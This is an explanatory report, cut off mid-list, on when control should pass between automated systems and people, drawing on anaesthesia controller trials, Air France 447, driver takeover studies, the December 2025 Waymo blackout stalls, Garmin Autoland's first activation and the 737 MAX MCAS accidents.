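In routine surgery, closed-loop systems usually keep patients closer to the target depth of anesthesia than anesthesiologists do. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes the most recent large review, which covers 17 randomised trials with 1,898 patients. Automatic control increased the time that BIS stayed within 10 units of the target by 17.6%. The systems mainly avoided overly deep anesthesia, since the time with BIS above 60, where anesthesia is too light, did not differ. Patients also came off the breathing tube sooner.

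The evidence in two reviews from 2017 favored automatic control. *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (2017) covered 36 randomised trials of medical controllers, 15 of them for anesthetic drugs, and the results varied widely. *Closed-loop delivery systems versus manually controlled administration of total IV Anesthesia* (Cabrini et al., 2017) found that the typical gap between measured and target anesthetic depth was about 6 percentage points smaller under automatic control, though the size of the benefit also varied widely between trials.

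In a later, more cautious review, *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann found that patients recovered 1.3 minutes sooner when propofol was given automatically, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes.

The AsisTIVA trial shows why "time on target" needs closer examination. Nagata and colleagues randomly assigned 120 patients at five Japanese hospitals to the system or to manual control. They measured how much of the operation each group spent with adequate sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation.

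| Share of the operation | AsisTIVA | Anesthesiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate sedation | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Adequate pain relief | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Adequate muscle relaxation | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| All three at once | 87.2% | 65.2% |

The 22-point difference in the last row comes mostly from muscle relaxation, which Nagata and colleagues consider less important than the other two. The difference in sedation was 6.5 points. An anesthesiologist who takes over from a suspect controller therefore loses only a little accuracy in ordinary conditions, which is a good reason to hand over control when in doubt.

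Joosten and colleagues tested whether automatic control had a benefit that patients might notice. They randomly assigned 90 patients aged 60 or over who were having planned non-cardiac surgery to manual care or to three automatic controllers, one each for anesthetic drugs, fluids and ventilation. A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point test of thinking and memory had fallen by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the automatic group.

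That result is fragile. The difference was statistically significant in the planned analysis (p = 0.033) but not in a second one that adjusted for each patient's starting score (p = 0.14). The groups did not differ on a battery of other cognitive tests. Three specialists in the system managed every patient in the automatic group, while colleagues outside the study managed the rest, so the comparison was partly between different doctors.

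Automatic control is not always better. Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, tested a system that adjusted only the remifentanil in 52 adults having burn surgery in Lille. The two groups spent 37% and 43% of the time at the target depth, not a significant difference.

### From routine operations to emergencies

These trials provide little evidence about which way control should pass in a crisis. Joosten and colleagues excluded patients with the most severe illness or an irregular heartbeat, and Nagata and colleagues excluded heart and vascular surgery. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a later trial that used AsisTIVA, enrolled 79 patients who were healthy or had only mild disease.

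The trials also left much of the emergency work to people. In Brussels, the anesthesiologist could give extra fluid without using the controller if the patient bled suddenly. Good results for that group therefore reflect both the controller and the doctor.

Sensor failure barely affected the AsisTIVA figures for sedation. A BIS reading outside the target range counted against either group only while the monitor reported a good signal, although the anesthesiologist could also judge the sedation inadequate on other grounds. The trial did not measure whether raising the propofol during a bad signal was better than holding it steady or handing over control. Comparison with the manual group does not answer this either, because those anesthesiologists also used BIS and would have lost the same reading.

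Detecting rare failures requires far larger trials. If half of the 1,898 patients in the 2026 review had automatic control, the review covered about 950 automated operations. A dangerous sensor failure that happens once in 2,000 operations would have a 62% chance of not appearing in any of them.

Better control of a measurement may also fail to improve patients' outcomes. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a review of controllers that give blood-pressure drugs, found that the controllers kept pressure in range for longer, but found no significant difference in adverse events or time in intensive care. All of its pooled blood-pressure results came from surgery.

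Override rates may indicate how often a controller gets into difficulty. In the Brussels trial, anesthesiologists overrode the upper limit on propofol in 9 of 45 patients and on remifentanil in 13. Joosten and colleagues report that no patient needed more than one override. If they counted both drugs together, anesthesiologists stepped in for 22 patients, nearly half the group.

But these overrides raised a safety limit to keep BIS in range, so they show that fixed limits suited only some patients and that a person had to decide when to exceed them. They are not evidence that the controller had misread the patient. In the AsisTIVA trial, one of the 60 patients in the automatic group left the study during surgery. Nagata and colleagues had planned for 5% to switch to manual control.

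In both trials an anesthesiologist watched the patient throughout, but that may change. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* lists as one benefit of closed-loop systems that one anesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room. Sounding an alarm and handing control to the anesthetist would then be a weaker fallback, because the anesthetist might be dealing with another alarm and could not check from a distance whether a drug line had come loose.

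### When a ventilator fails

Handing control to a person works much better when a ventilator fails. Hospitals keep a self-inflating bag near the patient. A clinician disconnects the ventilator, attaches the bag to the breathing tube and squeezes it every five or six seconds while watching the chest rise. The bag needs no electricity, and staff learn to use it early in their training. The clinician only has to keep enough air moving until someone fixes or replaces the machine, which doesn't require the ventilator's precision.

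Hand ventilation occupies one person completely. If the failed machine was also supplying an anesthetic gas, someone has to keep the patient asleep with an injected drug instead.

The bag also helps the clinician tell whether the problem is in the machine or the patient. If the bag squeezes easily, the chest rises and the oxygen level recovers, the fault was probably in the ventilator or its hoses. If the bag is hard to squeeze, the breathing tube may be blocked or the lungs may have got worse. The clinician can start squeezing before knowing the cause, because the patient needs air in either case.

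## Handing control to people: time, readiness and training

A pilot, driver or signaller who takes over from a machine usually has to work out what it was doing, choose what to do next and then do it well, sometimes within seconds. A person who would do better than the machine after a minute to settle in may still cause an accident in the first ten seconds. Few takeovers let people act before they understand the problem, as a clinician can by squeezing a ventilator bag before knowing why the ventilator failed.

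### Five parts of readiness

*Readiness* is whether the receiver can take control safely when the handoff happens. It has five parts, and a handoff can fail if any one of them is missing.

| Part | What the receiver needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state of the system and the reason for the handoff | A signaller takes over a level crossing but loses the camera view of it |
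| Attention | Eyes and mind on the task | A driver is reading when the car signals |
| Skill | The ability to do the task in the degraded conditions | A pilot has never flown by hand at cruising height without a speed reading |
| Time | Enough seconds to respond before harm occurs | A radio beam goes wrong when an airliner is 50 feet above the runway |
| Availability | Freedom from other work | A remote operator is already helping another robot |

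A designer can check the time by adding up what a handoff takes:

time needed = wait for a free person + time to notice + time to understand + time to act.

The total time a person needs to take control has to be shorter than the time until harm occurs. A driver who needs one second to notice a signal, three to understand the road ahead and two to steer can take over in time if the car gives seven seconds' notice. If the driver also needs two seconds to put down a phone, the response comes a second too late. A remote operator with three one-minute requests already waiting needs three minutes to clear the queue, and better steering skills will not shorten that wait.

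### How automation takes away practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why readiness can decline as machines improve. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. People keep the rest, which mostly means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
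2. People lose skills they do not use. Their timing and fine control get worse, and they find it harder to recall what they know about the process.
3. A takeover usually happens because something is wrong. The operator may need to take unusual actions, and so should be more skilled and less busy than average.
4. The operator is therefore least practised in the situations that require the most practice.

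Bainbridge illustrates the second step with operators who must move a process to a new level. Experienced operators make a few well-timed changes and the process settles smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction.

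Watching the machine does not replace practice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Operators who control a plant by hand build up a picture of its current state, which helps them predict what it will do. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but an operator who has to take over at once must act without it.

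The argument is weaker for tasks that people can practise without a real failure, such as hand ventilation in hospitals. Bainbridge also notes that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training.

Some flying skills fade faster than others. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. An hour of hand-flying in good weather would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

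Bainbridge's argument is also consistent with automation reducing accidents overall. If a machine fails once in 100 trips and its well-practised operator mishandles 1% of the failures, there is one accident in 10,000 trips. If a better machine fails once in 10,000 trips but its unpractised operator mishandles 20% of the failures, there is one in 50,000. Each takeover is 20 times as likely to end in an accident, but there are a fifth as many accidents overall. The operator's lack of practice is still worth fixing, because it causes 19 in every 20 of the remaining accidents.

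### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The autopilot was flying the plane at about 35,000 feet, with the nose 2.5 degrees above the horizon. The co-pilots expected some turbulence. They turned slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather, and slowed a little.

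An A330 measures its airspeed with three *Pitot probes*, tubes that face into the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, although their heaters were working. The autopilot's computers compare the three speeds and can ignore one that differs from the others, but they need at least two valid readings. When fewer than two remained, the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the automatic control of engine thrust.

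The loss of valid speeds also switched the flight controls to *alternate law*, a mode without the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a *stall*, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilots lost the autopilot, their speed readings and the stall protection at almost the same time.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
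|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot on the right took control and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly, twice |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds. He then read out warning messages in a disorganised way and told his colleague several times to descend |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display became correct again. The aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots |
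| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up |
| About 1 minute | All three displayed speeds agreed again, at 185 knots |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing everyone on board |

The aircraft had climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed as it rose, and then stalled. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds. It stopped soon after the captain came back, while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds had become invalid again. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds became valid and the warning restarted.

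All five parts of readiness failed to some degree. The pilots first had false information and later a misleading alarm. They had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and their most experienced colleague was out of the cockpit. They were also attending to a stream of messages while the aircraft climbed. As for skill, AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

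Both co-pilots had done an unreliable-speed exercise in a simulator four to six months earlier, but French investigators found that the crew never connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The stall exercises in their simulator records dated from 1998 for one and 2004 for the other.

The accident fits Bainbridge's argument. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, so most of his time was in cruise, where the autopilot normally has control. But one accident cannot show how often pilots handle the same failure well. It also had causes that better-prepared pilots could not have removed. AVweb reports that authorities already knew the probes could ice up but had not made airlines replace them.

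### Could the machine have kept control?

The autopilot could not keep flying as designed because it relied on speed readings. But the aircraft could still measure the angle of its nose and wings, and its engines still worked. A simpler automatic mode could have held the nose at 2.5 degrees, kept the wings level and left the thrust alone. The aircraft already did the last of these. When the automatic thrust control disconnected, the engines stayed locked at their existing setting until a pilot changed it.

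Such a mode would probably have done better than the crew that night, because all the speed readings were correct again after about a minute. It would have worked like an anesthesia controller that holds its last drug rate while someone checks the sensor.

This is easier to see in hindsight, because the automation could not predict that the ice would clear so soon. In strong turbulence, or if the aircraft really had been slowing down, a fixed nose angle and thrust might have let the speed drift into a dangerous range. Engineers would have to compare that risk with the risk of giving a startled pilot full control at once, using data from many such failures.

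The automation could also keep control temporarily. It could hold the aircraft steady for half a minute, alert the pilots that the airspeed readings are unreliable, and hand over once they confirm that they are ready. The pilots would still take control, but they would understand more about the problem when they did.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have run far more takeover experiments with automated cars than with aircraft. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered average takeover times from 129 studies. All the cars steered and controlled their own speed, but in some studies the driver still had to supervise. According to the summary of the paper by SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within each study, looked for patterns between studies, and combined both kinds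 of evidence in a statistical model.

All three methods gave similar answers. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner on average when:

- the situation was more urgent
- they were not holding a device or looking at another task
- they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment
- the car signalled with a sound or vibration, rather than only a visual message or nothing at all.

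Age had no consistent effect.

Faster takeovers in urgent situations are not necessarily better ones. Drivers may respond faster in an emergency because they have to, and more slowly when they have time. Liang et al. (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, point out that when drivers have longer to take over, they generally take longer but perform better. A car that gives two seconds' notice may therefore produce shorter takeover times but worse driving than one that gives ten.

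Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. If 95 drivers in 100 take over in 2.5 seconds and the other five need 12, the average is about three seconds. If a designer allows seven seconds, more than twice the average, one driver in 20 will still be too late. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that their own analysis has this limitation, because collisions come from the outliers. They add that the analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well they then drove. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so a distracting task can delay the slowest drivers more than the typical one.

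Drivers do better when they have already experienced a takeover, which suggests that training could help, but the experiments probably exaggerate the benefit. Someone who has just had one takeover in a simulator has good reason to expect another, while the owner of a reliable car might go a year without one.

Even drivers' state before they take over is uncertain. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies of cars that steer themselves under supervision found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some studies also recorded many more glances away from the road.

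### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

If Bainbridge is right, people should do worse after a failure when the machine had been doing more of the task. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, tested this by combining data from 18 experiments. They ranked the systems by *degree of automation*, which is low for a system that only gathers and analyses information and high for one that also chooses and carries out the action.

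They compared how well people and machines performed in routine conditions and when the automation failed, how hard people worked, and how well they understood the situation. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it left people less aware of the situation and less able to recover from a failure. These problems were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

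This suggests that when a person is the fallback, the machine could analyse the situation and leave the choice of action to the person, who would then stay in practice. Rare takeovers would be safer but routine performance somewhat worse, so this design is worthwhile only if failures are frequent or serious enough.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern holds in complex workplaces. They did not find the trade-off among professional operators in a nuclear control-room simulator. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should not expect experiments on simpler tasks to predict performance in a control room. A trained crew with procedures, colleagues and several displays may recover from a failure that one volunteer at a desk could not.

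Given this disagreement, designers can treat the 18 experiments as good evidence that heavy automation can weaken a person's recovery, but not as a guide to how much it will do so in a given workplace. A hospital or railway would have to test its own staff on its own equipment to find that out.

### The San Francisco power cut

Even a well-informed, skilled and attentive person cannot keep up if too many machines need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that videos showed robotaxis from Waymo, which runs driverless cars, stopped at dark junctions while other cars swerved around them.

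Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage produced so many of these requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

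Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that remote staff give advice, which the car can use or reject, so these requests were not strictly handoffs. But a car that waits for advice depends on a person's availability just as much as one that waits for a driver. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, which is enough only if cars seldom request advice at the same time.

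Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars operated without notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests began to far exceed their usual number. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The sun sets in San Francisco shortly before five in late December, so darkness may have made the cars less certain, although the company did not give this as a cause.

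An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. If 20 assistants each answer one request a minute, they can handle 20 a minute with little waiting. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five every minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 14 minutes to reach an assistant, even though each assistant is working as well as before. The stopped cars can then obstruct other robotaxis, which may also need help. Stanford CIS warned that staff may have trouble clearing such gridlock if they handle each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

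Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The company cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops as cars, since only 829 cars were there. SFCTA also counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

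The stops harmed people who had never agreed to be part of the fallback. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency workers had to move at least two cars themselves. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. City officials told Waymo that removing its cars was not their job, and the company's representatives accepted that.

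Waymo responded mainly by having its cars request help less often. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now mark a region as having a blackout, and its director of product management said cars there don't need to contact remote assistance at traffic lights that are out. A sudden rise in requests also alerts staff so they can step in sooner. Waymo described its old confirmation rule as a precaution from early deployment that it was now adapting to a larger fleet.

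The change moves a decision from people to machines because conditions got worse. This makes sense if the cars cross most dark junctions safely and the human check mainly adds delay. But police directed traffic at some dark junctions during the outage, and there a car has to obey the officer instead of treating the junction as a four-way stop. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A better rule might let cars cross empty dark junctions without asking and save requests to the scarce human assistants for junctions where someone is standing in the road.

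### Designing time for people to think

Because operators have little time to respond once an accident begins, nuclear engineers commonly design a plant so that its safety does not depend on any operator action for the first 30 minutes. This interval is called a *grace period*. Automatic systems shut the reactor down and start cooling it while the operators find out what has happened. Some newer designs extend the period to 72 hours by using gravity and natural circulation to move cooling water.

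A reactor cannot be left alone after shutdown as a stopped train can, because its fuel keeps producing heat. The automation has to keep working through the grace period before people must act, using power, sensors and water that the original fault has not disabled. Another 30 minutes of ordinary autopilot would not have helped Air France 447 if the autopilot had followed the false airspeed readings.

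Bainbridge matches the design to the speed of the failure:

| Time before harm | Who should respond |
|---|---|
| A few seconds | Reliable automation |
| Longer, but too short for a full diagnosis | A person with a thoroughly practised response, with automation doing whatever the person has no time for |
| Several minutes or more | A person, who can work out the cause first |

She concludes that engineers should not build a process if it can fail within seconds, they cannot build a reliable automatic response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She recommends automatic shutdown for a process that is simple and cheap to shut down.

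Operators may still be tempted to act during a grace period, when they don't have to, so they also need to know when to leave the machine alone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically after a cooling failure. Within about five minutes, operators who had misread the state of the reactor cut the flow of water, and the core later partly melted.

### Rehearsing a failed automatic landing

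Pilots who land in fog train both to rely on the automation and to take over from it. Bernage sets out the European requirements for this training. In the classroom, pilots study which failures can occur, what they must be able to see at decision height, and how to respond to a failure above or below the alert height. In the simulator, they first fly normal approaches, including automatic landings and missed approaches. Instructors then introduce engine fires, electrical faults, large deviations from the radio beams and the sudden incapacity of one pilot.

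Pilots practise taking over from a failed autopilot both above and below decision height, because above it they may not have seen the runway yet, and below it they have seen enough to continue but have only seconds left.

The minimum amount of practice is modest.

| Stage of training | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Initial simulator training | 6 approaches |
| Simulator check | 1 approach that ends in a go-around and 1 automatic approach |
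| Supervised airline flights, Category II with manual landing | 3 landings after disconnecting the autopilot |
| Supervised airline flights, Category III | 2 automatic landings |

The last two numbers fall to one if the pilot trained in a simulator of the highest grade, and some pilots need no supervised automatic landing. Pilots return to the simulator for regular training and checks. The FAA also requires recurrent training and recent experience.

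Six approaches cannot cover every combination of failure and height. Autopilot failures and beam deviations, each above and below decision height, take up four. That leaves two for normal approaches, engine fires, electrical faults and an incapacitated pilot. An airline that provides only the minimum six has to leave some of these out, so its pilots could face them for the first time in fog.

### Practising without signals

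Signallers need different practice, because degraded working demands memory and communication more than fast reactions. After the near misses at Tinsley's and Heaton Norris, RAIB wanted new signallers to learn what experienced ones know, including habits and local knowledge that formal courses leave out. It suggested mentoring, simulated scenarios and practical exercises. Local knowledge matters because Britain has about 500 signal boxes and signalling centres, some with mechanical levers and others with computer screens.

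Network Rail took almost five years to act fully on this recommendation, though it had planned to finish by September 2021. In a June 2025 letter for the rail regulator, Stewart (2025) reported that the company had commissioned two research projects and used their findings in a new procedure for selecting and training signallers. A supplier had also built a modular simulator that can present harder situations as a trainee progresses. The regulator then closed the recommendation.

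Closing it confirms that the company acted, but not that signallers now make fewer mistakes. An exercise based on Tinsley's would give a useful measure of that. The trainer could break one level crossing, keep the next one working behind a failed signal, and add several telephone calls. The trainer would then check whether the trainee remembers the working crossing while busy with the broken one.

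### Learning when not to take over

Training can teach people to take over too often. If all ten autopilot warnings in a simulator session require a takeover, a crew that always takes over gets a perfect score. If five of the ten are cases where the remaining autopilot should finish the landing after one autopilot fails, the same crew scores 50%. Instructors can find this fault only if they include cases where the right response is to keep monitoring, such as the failure of one of two autopilots below the alert height.

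Training for railway and operating theatre staff could follow the same principle. A signaller could practise keeping trains stopped while a manager asks for a restart. An anaesthetist could face two identical jumps in the depth-of-anaesthesia reading, one from a loose electrode and one from a waking patient, and have to look for evidence to tell them apart. The score should count needless takeovers as well as missed ones, weighted by the harm each would do.

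Bainbridge adds that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. She recommends teaching general strategies for finding the cause of a fault, and finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also suggests letting operators control the real process by hand for a short period each shift. Operators may control the process less well than the machine does, so this practice belongs in mild conditions, where a mistake does little harm and the automation can take control back.

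### Does the training work in real events?

Little direct evidence shows that training for handoffs improves performance in real emergencies. In the driving experiments, drivers handled a takeover better after an earlier one, but both often took place in the same simulator on the same day. The crash of Air France 447 shows that an exercise completed a few months earlier may not help when the real event looks different.

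Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design. Training could make the problem worse if managers conclude from a good simulator score that people are a dependable fallback, and then automate more of the work or give each operator more machines to supervise.

Real takeovers are usually too rare to show whether training works. If a course cut the share of takeovers that go wrong from 10% to 5%, researchers would need to compare more than 400 real takeovers by trained people with as many by untrained people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few airlines or railways will ever have that many. Simulators can produce enough takeovers, but the test resembles a real emergency only if crews do not know when the failure is coming and have not rehearsed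 that exact case.

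## Handing control to machines: triggers, overrides and responsibility

A machine can usually take control at once, because it doesn't get distracted or out of practice. But taking over may still be a mistake, because the person may be coping well or doing something sensible that the machine cannot interpret, and there is often no time to ask.

### Three inferences before taking control

A machine that takes control on its own initiative has to infer that conditions are bad, that the person is not coping, and that its action will help, because it cannot observe any of these directly.

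| Inference | Typical evidence | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions are bad | A sensor reading outside its normal range | The sensor has failed, or the reading has a harmless cause |
| The person is not coping | No response, or an action that seems not to fit | The person is busy, has chosen to wait or knows something the machine does not |
| The machine's action will help | The machine's position, a map, the state of its own equipment | The action relies on the same faulty sensor, starts too late or works against what the person is doing |

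If a machine gets each of three inferences right 95 times in 100 and the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 86 times in 100. In practice the errors are often linked, because one broken sensor can both create a false emergency and misdirect the response to it.

The second inference is usually the hardest. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish three ways to lose track of a situation: failing to notice something, failing to understand what it means, and failing to predict what will happen next. Any of these could keep a driver from braking, and so could a sensible plan to change lanes in a moment. In all four cases, the machine detects only that the driver is not pressing the brake pedal.

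### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin, a US maker of aircraft electronics, designed Emergency Autoland to land small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces the idea to a Learjet that lost cabin pressure in October 1999. Its pilots did not answer air traffic controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board.

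The FAA first approved Garmin's Emergency Autoland system in 2020. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a guarded button. According to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, it can also start by itself if the cabin loses pressure, the autopilot has had to level out unstable flight, or the pilot does nothing for a long time. The system then chooses an airport, flies there using satellite navigation, lands and brakes to a stop.

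Loss of cabin pressure is a trigger because people at high altitude can pass out within minutes without extra oxygen. Twin & Turbine (2023) describes a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, whose windshield cracked at 27,000 feet in 2007. The crew released the cabin pressure, but they had turned off the oxygen supply before the flight, and they passed out. They regained consciousness at 7,800 feet and landed the badly damaged aircraft.

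A King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, on 20 December 2025 with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. The aircraft automatically began an emergency descent, and then Autoland took over. Autoland selected an airport near Denver and flew the aircraft there, repeatedly broadcasting a message that included the words "pilot incapacitation".

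Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator explained that the pilots decided to leave Autoland on and watch it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why cabin pressure had failed. The operator also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The aircraft landed safely and flew again the next day.

Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that this was still the only recorded real-world activation in October 2026, although more than 2,500 aircraft had the system. Autoland had therefore not yet rescued anyone from the emergency it was designed for.

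### What the trigger measured

| Measured | Inferred | Was the inference right? |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin pressure had fallen too low | The people on board were in danger | Yes, although their masks reduced the danger |
| Nobody had cancelled the descent or responded as the system required | The pilots could not fly | No |

Accounts of the second measurement differ slightly. *Twin & Turbine* describes a B200 that levels off at 15,000 feet and starts Autoland if it records no pilot interaction within one minute. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the condition is that the crew has not switched off the emergency descent. Neither test measures consciousness, because a conscious pilot who is content with the descent leaves it running, just as one who has fainted does.

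Suppose that in 100 losses of pressure, ten crews pass out and 90 stay conscious. If one in ten of the conscious crews lets the system continue, Autoland will take over from ten unconscious crews and nine conscious ones. Starting the landing might be reasonable in all 19 cases, but the announcement that the pilot is incapacitated would be false in almost half of them.

The announcement matters because other people act on it. The Civil Aviation Authority tells airport and air traffic staff to assume a medical emergency on board when Autoland activates. In Colorado, the tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no working radio, and later closed the airport. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio added that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change that.

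A third state between "pilot flying" and "pilot incapacitated" would have avoided most of this. The system could prompt the pilots to press a button if they are conscious but want the landing to continue, then change its message and give them back the radio. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports that Garmin told AIN in June 2026 that it was learning from the event and that the system had performed as expected. The system did fly the aircraft as intended, but its design had not allowed for a capable crew.

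### Why a conscious crew changes the calculation

Garmin and the FAA based the safety case for Garmin's automatic landing system on the assumption that nobody on board could fly the plane. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the system was meant for a "post-catastrophic" event. Automatic landing systems for airliners must have duplicate or triplicate equipment. Garmin was allowed to meet a lower standard of reliability, which made its system affordable for small aircraft.

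Invented numbers show why that is reasonable, and when it stops being so. Suppose an automatic landing fails once in 100 attempts.

| Who is on board | Chance of a crash without Autoland | With Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers and an unconscious pilot | 95% | 1% |
| Two capable pilots | 0.1% | 1% |

The machine is far better than the alternative for passengers whose pilots are incapacitated, but it makes a crash ten times as likely when the pilots are capable. Which way control should pass therefore depends on whether the crew is judged able to fly, even when the cabin pressure is equally low.

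Bad weather, mountains and an unexplained fault would raise the pilots' own risk above 0.1%, perhaps above the machine's. But Autoland also has limitations that a pilot could compensate for. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that the system does not detect other aircraft, does not follow instructions from the collision-avoidance system and may land on a runway that airport traffic is not using. It also will not go around if something blocks the runway. The Air Current notes that the B200's flight manual did not mention this last limitation, so a crew supervising the system might not have known about it.

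The manual limited the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator relied on a US rule that lets the pilot in command deviate from any rule to the extent an emergency requires.

In *He Says, She Says*, a pair of columns for King Air owners, flying instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about the crew's choice. Joe Casey has run thousands of pressure-loss exercises, and in his experience the pilots who do best take the controls first, while the worst start pressing buttons. He thinks this flight did not need saving, and worries that its success will teach pilots to turn to automation. Deanna Casey thinks the crew's decision was right but not the only right one. She would probably have taken over herself, because a pilot can choose the airport and the runway and talk to controllers. She also objects to armchair critics of a decision made amid noise and stress.

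Both argue from experience, not from a comparison of outcomes. Their views are more compatible than they first appear. Leaving the machine in control for the first few minutes gave the pilots time to check their oxygen and work out what had happened. The case for taking control back grew stronger near the airport, where the ability to go around is most useful. The crew could take control back at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button.

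### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed all 346 people on board the two planes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’*. In both accidents, an automatic system repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX because of a false reading from one sensor.

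The 737 MAX's engines are heavier and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to raise the nose in some conditions. AVweb's *Lion Air* explains that Boeing added the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like the older models. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

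MCAS activated based on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. The aircraft had two vanes to measure it, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The system failed in a loop:

1. The vane gave a reading that was much too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
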